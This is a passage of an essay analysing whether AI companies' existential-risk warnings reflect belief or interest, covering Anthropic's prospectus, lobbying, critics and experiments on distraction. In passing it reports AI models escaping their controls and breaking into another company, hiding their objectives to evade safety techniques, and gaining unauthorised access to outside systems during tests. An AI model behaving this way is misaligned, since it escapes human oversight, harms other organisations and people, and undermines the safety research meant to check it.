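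According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the draft, that the team had gone further than it was meant to, and that the company had made mistakes. If his account is accurate, the draft is poor evidence of his own motives but better evidence of what Anthropic does when its lobbyists write the details, and legislators have to deal with those lobbyists.

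This draft is the strongest evidence in the record for the capture explanation. The campaigners and the company had backed the same general cause but differed over the clauses that would have restrained the company, which is where Yandle's account suggests looking. The campaigners found out only because someone leaked the text. The draft shows that the company wanted milder restraints than its allies did, but not that it made up the danger to get them.

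### Employees and the public

A warning can also help a company keep its staff. Some of the few people who can build frontier models are afraid of them. If their chief executive called the danger imaginary, they might leave for a competitor or criticise the company in public. A chief executive who shares their fear gives them a reason to stay, and may also increase public trust in the company.

If this account is right, executives will say roughly what their most worried employees are saying, soon after those employees speak up. That fits what happened in September 2026, when Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned and took its key phrase from the employees' statement. The timing doesn't prove that he was placating anyone, since he and his staff had read the same reports about the same accident. But he could hardly have dismissed Coxon's fears after Hubinger, who still worked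 for him, had publicly endorsed them.

City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Anthropic, in its more formal reply, pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. The company was using its safety record to reassure people. Lansing thinks this kind of open self-criticism is good public relations, because visible steps such as supporting SB 53 make a company look trustworthy to a suspicious public.

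Ahmadzai (2026) argues in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* that talk of AI "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the machine. In July, people at OpenAI chose the test, the controls and the pace of work. If the public remembers only that a model escaped, it may not ask about those people. Ahmadzai is right that the wording matters, because "The model escaped" and "OpenAI failed to contain its model" describe the same event, but only the second names the company.

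But OpenAI's request about SB 53 would require developers to monitor models during training and would put them at fault if they did not. If the companies' main purpose were to escape blame, we would expect them to avoid new duties to control their models. Ahmadzai goes much further than the evidence when he says that concern for human welfare plays no part in the warnings, since even a frightened person can describe a risk in a way that shifts blame.

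If a company's conduct contradicts its warnings, the warnings also do little for its standing with staff. Coxon had heard Anthropic's warnings for years, and he quit because he thought the company was racing anyway.

### What a company tells investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Warnings in a prospectus benefit a company in a different way, by helping to protect it from lawsuits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares if the prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out an important fact. If the share price falls after an AI accident, a company that listed such accidents among its risks has a much better defence.

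The law therefore gives companies reason to list many risks, word them cautiously and cover anything that could hurt shareholders. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried to guess how the lawyers would phrase it. The same month, The State of AI, a small news site, observed that Anthropic had discussed existential risk for five years with unusually few consequences, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign a description of it.

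Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's. But the risk of extinction explains little of this length, since the same section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that does not threaten humanity, has 50,400 words.

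The passage on existential risk is a single sentence, which Lansing quotes in full. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and by researchers, regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers lack appropriate safeguards. The risk is a particular concern if someone misuses such systems or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy. The sentence includes no probability, date or name. Anthropic reports that some people are concerned but doesn't quite say that the company shares their concern.

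Anthropic's staff have spoken about the danger more directly outside its S-1 filing. Hubinger wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission and still sound like a normal company, and that it plays the danger down "quite a lot".

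If talk of extinction impressed investors, the prospectus would be the natural place for it. Anthropic could have put a vivid forecast in the founders' letter to prospective shareholders, but the parts Ortutay quotes are milder. The founders write that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they started the company to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. Lawyers probably toned down the language throughout, so the mild wording is only modest evidence against the advertising explanation.

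The more specific passages are more useful to a reader who wants to know about the danger, and Nolan quotes several. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident. Mills adds that four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that in one case a model read somebody's personal information.

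Even these passages are about money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and suggests that AI needs a second kind of prospectus covering those. The law does not require one. An accident in which a model hurt a million people would belong in the filing mainly because it might lead to lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers.

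According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus that its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Amodei urged great caution about the same process in his September essay. The two statements would be consistent if a limit applied to the whole industry, and Mowshowitz says the prospectus makes clear that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Still, someone who read only the essay would expect a more reluctant company than someone who read the prospectus would.

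Legal duty explains why the document exists and much of its style, but not warnings from years when Anthropic had no plans to sell shares. It may, though, have limited what Amodei could say in September. Lansing notes that a draft of the prospectus was already on file with the regulator when Coxon resigned. If Amodei had called the fears baseless, he would have contradicted his own company's filing.

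### What Alexander and Lovely refute

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all these suspicions "clearly false". He argues that independent experts are just as worried as company leaders, that the leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

Alexander cites surveys of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the cases of Hinton and Bengio. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Bengio, who had no company to promote, turned to activism the same year. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, doesn't share their fear and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander also lists people who gave up money. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

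People with nothing to sell also fear AI, so AI companies did not invent the fear to sell products. Companies could still exploit a fear that already exists. The fear also has no bearing on whether a particular bill is fair. Hinton's worry about extinction, for example, is not evidence that evaluators should be paid by the companies they evaluate.

The second reason has the best evidence. On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, and other people interested in AI safety. The record runs to 62 pages. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. He had no product to advertise, competitor to burden, staff to keep or shares to sell, so none of the business explanations can account for where his concern came from.

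In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could be made to cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. According to the New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

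So Amodei had the central idea of his 2026 essay nine years earlier. A coalition would then have restrained his employer, whose president saw no profit in it. By Karpf's account Anthropic is now ahead, and an agreed limit could help keep it there. Amodei's proposal stayed much the same while what he stood to gain from it changed, which is strong evidence that self-interest did not produce it. But self-interest might still affect which version he prefers, when he publishes it and how hard he fights over the details. The leaked bill concerns those details, so a transcript from 2013 can't be used to defend it.

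Alexander's evidence about Amodei also doesn't automatically apply to other executives. Altman wrote about the danger before OpenAI existed, too, but his public warnings faded and then came back. His early posts show that he had thought about extinction, but not why he stopped mentioning it and later started again.

Lovely's survey of executives argues against the broader claim that the technology industry as a whole benefits from talk of extinction. In late 2024, nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, but Musk was the only current head of a large technology company who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Lovely asks why more of them did not join in if such warnings served their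 interests.

He recounts that in 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. Zuckerberg evidently expected the warnings to lead to regulation that he would not like.

A specialist company could still gain from warnings that would hurt a giant. Amazon and Microsoft already have customers, and an image as the careful developer would add little to their business. Anthropic was a newcomer in 2021 and had to give engineers and investors some reason to choose it. Lovely's evidence is therefore compatible with the idea that safety sets Anthropic apart from competitors, and it is also two years old. But it does contradict the simple rule that more money in AI means more talk of doom.

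Karpf and Serazio survive all of this better than the commentators Alexander had in mind, because they never claimed that the executives were lying.

### The price of warning

Alexander's last reason, that the plots would be stupid, depends on how much warnings hurt AI companies. The public seems to dislike AI. An NBC News poll of 1,000 people, cited by Axios, found that only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively, which made it less popular than the country's immigration enforcement agency. Several chief executives of AI companies privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, complained that they were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public".

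Nobody knows how much of this dislike comes from the warnings. People also worry about electricity bills, data centres and their jobs. Amodei's predictions about white-collar unemployment may have alarmed more people than his views on extinction. Gizmodo's *Anthropic is reportedly being upfront with would-be investors about AI backlash* relayed a report that Anthropic would list public hostility as a key risk in its prospectus.

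Anthropic in particular also risks a political backlash. In its IPO filing, it tells investors that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". It lists investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff as possible consequences, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The filing does not name Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September. Anthropic says it expects to keep speaking out anyway.

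Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. This dispute is often counted among Anthropic's losses from warning about AI risk, but it began with the refusal, and a company could warn about extinction while still selling to the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms.

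These drawbacks make a cynical plan look reckless, especially for a company about to sell shares. But they don't quite prove Alexander's point, because a warning could hurt the industry and still help the company that gives it. Amodei's warnings may lose every developer customers if they make the public wary of AI, but only Anthropic benefits if they also persuade people that it is the careful one. This may be one reason other companies find Anthropic so irritating.

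Being open about risks can also put a company at a disadvantage to quieter rivals. Anthropic tells investors that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny, and could impose stricter requirements on it than on less transparent competitors.

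## The interests and reasons of those who dismiss or redirect the warnings

Companies that warn about AI sometimes also want less alarm. In April 2026, five months before Sam Altman endorsed the call to slow down, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Fortune (2026) reported that the authorities found a manifesto in which he warned of human extinction caused by AI. The same article quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, as saying that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that expressing such thoughts publicly had consequences.

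An attack on his boss's home gave Lehane an obvious reason to say this. He also had an interest in saying it, because frightened voters tend to want restrictions on companies like his. Neither fact shows whether the warnings were exaggerated.

The same questions about belief, motive, interest, effect and truth apply to everyone else who resists warnings about existential risk. These people include both the Pentagon and campaigners against military AI, so calling them all sceptics hides their disagreements. Some think that talk of extinction takes attention from people whom AI already harms. Others accept that AI is dangerous but distrust the companies that say so. Still others, including Trump, think the danger is small or imaginary.

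### Critics concerned with present harms

In a 2023 Scientific American article, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender listed harms that AI already enables, including discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English, and management software that cheats workers out of their wages. Sarah Shoker, the former OpenAI employee, is most concerned about armies that already use AI to kill. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Intercept that the risks of military AI are "already existential" for civilians caught up in a war. He means that it threatens those civilians' lives, not that it could cause human extinction.

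These critics think talk of extinction moves attention and authority to the companies that build AI. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, makes this argument in detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI as capable as a human across most tasks.

AI Now's argument begins with the companies' claim that AGI is close. If AGI will arrive whatever any one company does, governments have an excuse not to deal with the AI systems people already use, and investors have a reason to pay for more data centres. The companies that already control the computing power and data benefit most. AI Now thinks warnings of extinction often have the same effects, because they also describe AI as immensely powerful. These warnings make AI look like something the United States must keep from China, and they reduce policy to a choice between speeding up AI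 development and slowing it down. The question of whether a welfare office should use a particular system at all has no obvious place in that debate.

AI Now calls the overlap between hype and warnings a coincidence. Its argument is mostly about the effects of warnings, so it could be correct even if everyone who issues them is sincere.

The complaint about authority is older. In a 2023 editorial, excerpted on the AI Now Institute's website, *Nature* objected that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation about AI risk. Amba Kak, the institute's director, accused industry leaders of boundary-work, telling *Nature* that their letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". If the main danger is that a future model escapes, the obvious experts are the people who build such models, but if it is that software wrongly turns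 down a family for a flat, the experts include housing lawyers and the family.

The critics also disagree about motives. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives talk about existential risk as a deliberate strategy, in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He points out that industries accused of harm, such as tobacco, usually reply that the evidence is too weak. AI executives, he says, instead point to a much larger harm in the future, which makes present harms look small and the builders look like the only people able to control their creations.

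As evidence, he cites American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 that discuss AI risks without mentioning societal collapse. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence on extinction that company heads had signed. A few seconds later she praised the companies' voluntary rules. According to Kayser-Bril, within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

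That sequence fits his theory, but other facts don't fit it well. He treats the 2023 pause letter as part of the strategy, though the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. When OpenAI lobbied over the EU's AI Act, it argued that its model was not by itself high-risk, which is closer to the old approach of downplaying the harm. The Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for both hiring software and the most capable general-purpose models, so talk of extinction did not stop legislators from addressing discrimination. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives secretly agreed on anything and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

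Some parts of AI Now's case have also held up better than others. The institute wrote of the "shallowness" of current models and cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. "Shallow" is a poor description of models that got around their controls and broke into another company in July 2026. The warnings also didn't obviously help investment that September, when stocks slipped at the prospect of a slower build-out and Trump used the race with China as a reason to reject them. But AI Now's point about authority doesn't depend on the models being weak, because even a true warning can give the companies too much say over the response.

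Some of these critics deny the larger danger and others only dispute its priority. Hanna and Bender called AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence and AGI get "outsized attention" while existing models urgently need governance. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill others.

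The difference affects how one might answer them. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. To dismiss extinction, a critic would therefore have to show that it is extremely improbable, not just call it speculative. This is a good reply to the editors, who urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday, but it has little force against AlgorithmWatch, which does not propose to ignore the risk.

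Critics who focus on AI's present harms have interests too. A nonprofit that studies discrimination will more easily get grants, press coverage and invitations to hearings if officials decide that discrimination comes first. Hanna and Bender complained that too many AI papers come from corporate laboratories and from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding. Researchers outside those groups would benefit if policymakers agreed, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

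### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The distraction hypothesis is sometimes a claim about intentions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes several versions. Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use them to seem focused on safety, and that politicians use them to distract from their failures to deal with present problems. The hypothesis also includes a claim about audiences, that people who hear about extinction will worry less about present harms. This claim is much easier to test.

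In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

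One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

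The table gives the effects of the headlines about existential risk, with adjusted P values in the last column. A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so with the usual threshold of 5% they could expect three or four false positives even if no headline had any effect. They adjusted the P values upwards to allow for this.

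| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
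| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, which rose more often than it fell. In the third experiment, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

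The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, where people's ratings of how serious the impact of immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points. After the adjustment, this fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the third experiment's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

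The researchers do not seem to have wanted to defend people who warn of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes calling the existential threat "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. In the University of Zurich's press release, she concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

These experiments measured worry, and a person can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. But if a foundation has $10 million to spend on AI and gives $6 million to research on extinction, it has $4 million left for everything else, however much its directors worry about discrimination. Legislators also have limited time for hearings, and editors have limited space on the front page.

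The experiments also did not test what happens when one story replaces another. The control group read nothing, so the researchers could see whether frightening headlines made people dismiss harms they already knew about. In a newspaper, an article on extinction may take the space of a report about someone police arrested because of a faulty face match, and readers who never see that report can't become worried by it. Participants also read just five short items once, in 2024, which is little compared with the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation.

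*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals but considers the questions about agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

The evidence is mixed on whether such warnings draw institutions' attention away from present harms. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government block a model only over a catastrophe and would have overridden some state laws, which is the sort of narrowing that critics fear. But total attention to AI can also grow. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the American public rose more in one week of September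 than in the whole previous year. Many lawmakers then called for regulation, and campaigners against present harms could use that opportunity too. Settling the question would require counting hearings, grants and articles about present harms before and after such warnings, and estimating what would have happened without them.

### Accepting the danger and distrusting the speaker

Some campaigners did use the opportunity. On 14 September, the day of Trump's "hoax" posts, Fight for the Future published *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement by its director, Evan Greer. The digital rights group has long fought the use of AI in surveillance and war. Greer wrote, "We can’t really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but added that people should believe them about the danger of the technology.

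Greer wants Congress to pass strict rules that hold companies accountable for harm they have done and prevent future harm. She says lawmakers "shouldn’t just do whatever the AI bros tell them to" and should listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and the communities AI affects most. She does not want the rules to undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, or entrench the largest companies.

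Greer can consistently say she doesn't trust the executives and still accept their warning, because a claim can be true even if the person making it is untrustworthy. Her distrust only means that their word adds little evidence. Suppose a landlord tells his tenants that the boiler may explode and that only his cousin should repair it. The tenants have good reason to distrust the advice about the cousin, but they can still leave the building and hire a different engineer to check the boiler.

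Greer also had reasons for concern that did not come from the executives. Her group had campaigned against military AI for years, and Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, had disclosed it before OpenAI admitted its part. The companies' interest most directly affects their advice on who should write the rules, and she rejects that advice.

The wording is less careful than the position. The group's introduction to Greer's statement describes the executives as calling for a "pause", though Amodei had ruled out a halt. Greer's "anything" is too strong, since a company's admission that its models misbehaved is useful even to someone who distrusts its proposals. Fight for the Future also has interests of its own. It depends on donations, which people may give more readily when they are alarmed, and its commitment to open source affects which rules it will accept.

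Critics can also accept the danger without trusting the companies by holding them to their own words, as the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* does. It implies that an executive who believes the warning should stop building AI, and that one who doesn't has misled the public. This argument doesn't depend on which executives are sincere or whether extinction will happen. But its conclusion needs another premise, because an executive can reply that competitors would carry on and that delay would also lead to deaths.

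People can also distrust AI executives' warnings only in part. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that it was "demonstrably false" to call the fear of extinction a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers had voiced it decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he acknowledges that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thinks they are mainly desperate for something to defuse a race that scares them.

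People can distrust the companies just as much without believing in superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls the leading companies "far too weird" to be expected to act reasonably. He wants AI research to continue but objects to the eccentric way a few companies pursue it. Greer and Newport have similar opinions of the companies, so those opinions can't explain why they disagree about the danger.

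### People who deny or minimise the danger

In September, Trump gave several reasons for dismissing the danger. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Stan, 2026), he thought that a strong president was a sufficient guardrail, that restrictions would help China, and that AI and data centres were "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". He also compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he considers another hoax.

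Trump claimed that President Xi Jinping had recently promised not to obstruct AI, but he did not say where Xi had made this promise, and China's minister of state security was warning at the time that AI endangered the country.

Trump also seems to think that some dangers from AI are real. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Someone who offers himself as the guardrail can't consistently say that AI poses no danger, though he can believe both that AI companies need restraint and that AI will never take over the world.

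He then asked when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Trump meant this as criticism of the executives' business sense. Alexander, who defends their sincerity, finds much the same behavior odd and concludes they must believe what they say. But the question makes sense only if the rules would ruin the companies. Stigler showed that industries have often asked for regulation they could survive more easily than their competitors. Amodei proposed outside evaluators and agreed limits on pace. A long pause might bankrupt a frontier company, but that was closer to Senator Sanders's proposal than to Amodei's.

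Trump has a lot to lose if the public believes the warnings. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, lists reasons AI appeals to him, including a booming stock market, a building programme he can point to and a race with China that America is winning. Basu thinks Trump has come to see the AI boom as his own, and the safety revolt as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Basu is inferring this motive, but it is plausible. Trump's political interest is less simple, because AI had become unpopular with voters and defending it could lose his party support.

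It can be hard to tell which response a person's interests favor. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's message as many fears in "one well-written tweet" and said that the free market, cooperation within industry and engagement with government could reduce the harm. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that his department was in a court dispute with Anthropic and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company. This conflict may have given him a reason to discredit anything that came out of Anthropic, but it could also have given him a reason to welcome the warning, because Coxon had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

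CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the investor and presidential adviser, thinks the fear is "becoming a panic" and that developers are responsible for making their technology safe. He blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a well-funded network that he says includes former Biden administration officials. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September backlash was a "psyop", a coordinated manipulation campaign, tied to the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI.

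Sacks is right that the movement is well funded, since technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. The money helps explain why so many people hear the warnings, but it doesn't show that they are false. Millions of people may well respond to a frightening resignation unprompted, so to show that there was a psyop, he would need evidence that somebody had arranged the reaction. His own interests are at least as plain. Venture capitalists tend to do well when technology companies grow quickly, and he advises a president who has staked a good deal on that growth. He would also leave safety to developers at a time when the heads of two of the largest were asking for outside evaluators.

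Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a coordinated campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left", and found that each one spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed groups such as Leading the Future.

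He has good evidence that people with a stake in the matter helped spread the backlash, but weaker evidence that anyone coordinated it. He searched for accounts that promoted this narrative, so he can't say how typical they are of people who doubt the danger. Some people who posted often had no known links to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed the fears as industry hype. A burst of posts after a widely discussed resignation doesn't prove coordination, and neither does the burst of warnings that Sacks found suspicious.

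Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and now teaches AI online and backs AI start-ups, thinks scenarios in which AI takes over owe more to science fiction than to science. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter published in The Batch around the time of California's SB 1047, he asked why well-informed people believe them. He wrote that large companies can use fear to burden competitors, including those that release open models, and entrepreneurs can use it to interest investors. Fear also attracts attention, lets a company or politician play the saviour, and creates customers for firms that help others comply with new laws, a conflict of interest he accused a prominent backer of SB 1047 of having.

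Ng also explained how incentives might change what people believe without anybody lying. Someone makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI and receives praise, so the next remark is stronger. After a few rounds, the speaker feels bound to stay consistent with earlier remarks. Ng says he has seen the first part of this happen. The same process should work equally well on sceptics. An engineer who gets applause for one joke about killer robots has a reason to make another, and may later be embarrassed to admit that an incident worried him.

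Ng is more careful about motives than most people in this dispute. He writes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He also says he is "strongly pro open source". This interest is relevant because his students and start-ups benefit from free models, but readers who know about it can allow for it.

Yann LeCun puts the danger near zero because he expects gradual progress, with good AI systems available to counter bad ones. His reassurance depends on developers recognising a bad system in time and having a better one ready, even while racing their competitors. Both sides can cite the July break-in, since OpenAI's controls failed but nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

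LeCun now runs his own AI company, but he held the same view before he had it, so the company can't be the source of that view. However, he worked at Meta at the time, and Meta also had a stake in the question. It released open models and opposed SB 1047, and rules based on a fear of extinction could have made its research and releases more expensive.

### When interests do not cancel out

If a stake in the outcome discredits a warning, it should also discredit a denial. Someone who ignores Amodei because Anthropic is about to sell shares should also ignore Jensen Huang, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Applying this rule to everyone would leave few people to listen to. The rule can favour one side only if the two sides' interests differ in size or in how they affect what people say, which they sometimes do.

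The amount of money at stake is one difference. Leading the Future planned to spend about six times as much on candidates who favour lighter regulation as Anthropic gave to a group on the other side. For an individual speaker, it matters more how much of their income depends on the answer. A slower AI build-out would hurt Nvidia's main business, while AlgorithmWatch would still have plenty of harmful software to investigate if it lost the argument about priorities.

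Some companies' interests are also clearer than others'. A chipmaker benefits in nearly every way when people are calm about AI, because customers keep building data centres and legislators don't interfere. A frontier company that warns about AI may impress investors but frighten customers and annoy the president, so even its executives may not know whether the warning will help the company. Self-interest therefore explains Huang's reassurance more easily than Amodei's warning.

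Profiting from a warning through regulation also usually takes several steps. The public has to believe the warning, legislators have to pass a law, and that law has to hurt competitors more than the company that asked for it. If each step has an even chance once the previous one has happened, the plan succeeds one time in eight. People who already profit from the way things are only need things to stay the same. The comparison is less favourable to those who warn when their reward is publicity, which can arrive the same day.

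Finally, a speaker's interest may affect one claim but not another. Ng's commitment to open models is a reason to look closely at what he says about rules for them, but a much weaker reason to question his description of the psychology of alarm. The same applies to Greer when she asks Congress to spare open source.

Comparing people with the same interest can show how much that interest explains. Lehane and Altman both work for OpenAI. In April Lehane called some of the warnings irresponsible, and in September Altman endorsed a warning about losing control of AI. These statements are compatible, since Altman could agree that some warnings go too far. But anyone who attributes both to what OpenAI stood to gain has to explain what changed in between. It might have been the company's preparations to sell shares or the July break-in.

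## How audiences infer motives and decide whom to trust

People who heard Altman's warning in September 2026 had to guess his motives from what they could see, such as his job, his audience and whether he seemed to be on their side. Few of them knew much about OpenAI's plans to sell shares. Psychologists have studied such guesses for decades, but most of their experiments concern rivers, courts or used cars, so applying the findings to AI takes some care.

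### Speakers who can't see the truth and speakers who won't say it

In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two kinds of bias that a listener may suspect in a speaker. A speaker with a *knowledge bias* has a distorted view of the facts, perhaps because of their background. A speaker with a *reporting bias* may see the facts clearly but is unwilling to report them, perhaps because the audience would object.

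In *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978), participants read about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. Changing its waste disposal drastically might get the company into financial trouble, while changing it gradually might ruin the river for good. In every version, a lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river, but participants learned different things about him. Some learned whether he had previously sided with environmental or industrial interests. Some learned whether he was addressing the company's workers, or environmentalists and businesspeople who lived off tourism.

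When the lawyer said what his background would predict, participants thought he was sincere but had a biased view of reality. When he said what his audience wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere. In both cases he was less persuasive than when he said something they did not expect. Wood explains this with two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. Listeners are less likely to think the facts led a speaker to make a statement if the speaker's background or situation would also explain it, and more likely to think so if the speaker had a reason to say something else.

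Critics of AI warnings suspect both that speakers say what suits their company and that they have spent too long among people who share their fears. Evidence against one bias may do nothing to rule out the other. Amodei talked with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before Anthropic existed. This should reassure critics who think he is serving the company's interests, but not those who think his social circle has skewed his views, because they would expect such a meeting in his past.

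Two listeners can also form opposite expectations of one speaker. Someone who thinks of Coxon as an Anthropic employee with unvested stock options will be surprised that he attacked the company, and may conclude that he felt compelled by the facts. Someone who thinks of him as a member of the AI safety movement will find his posts predictable.

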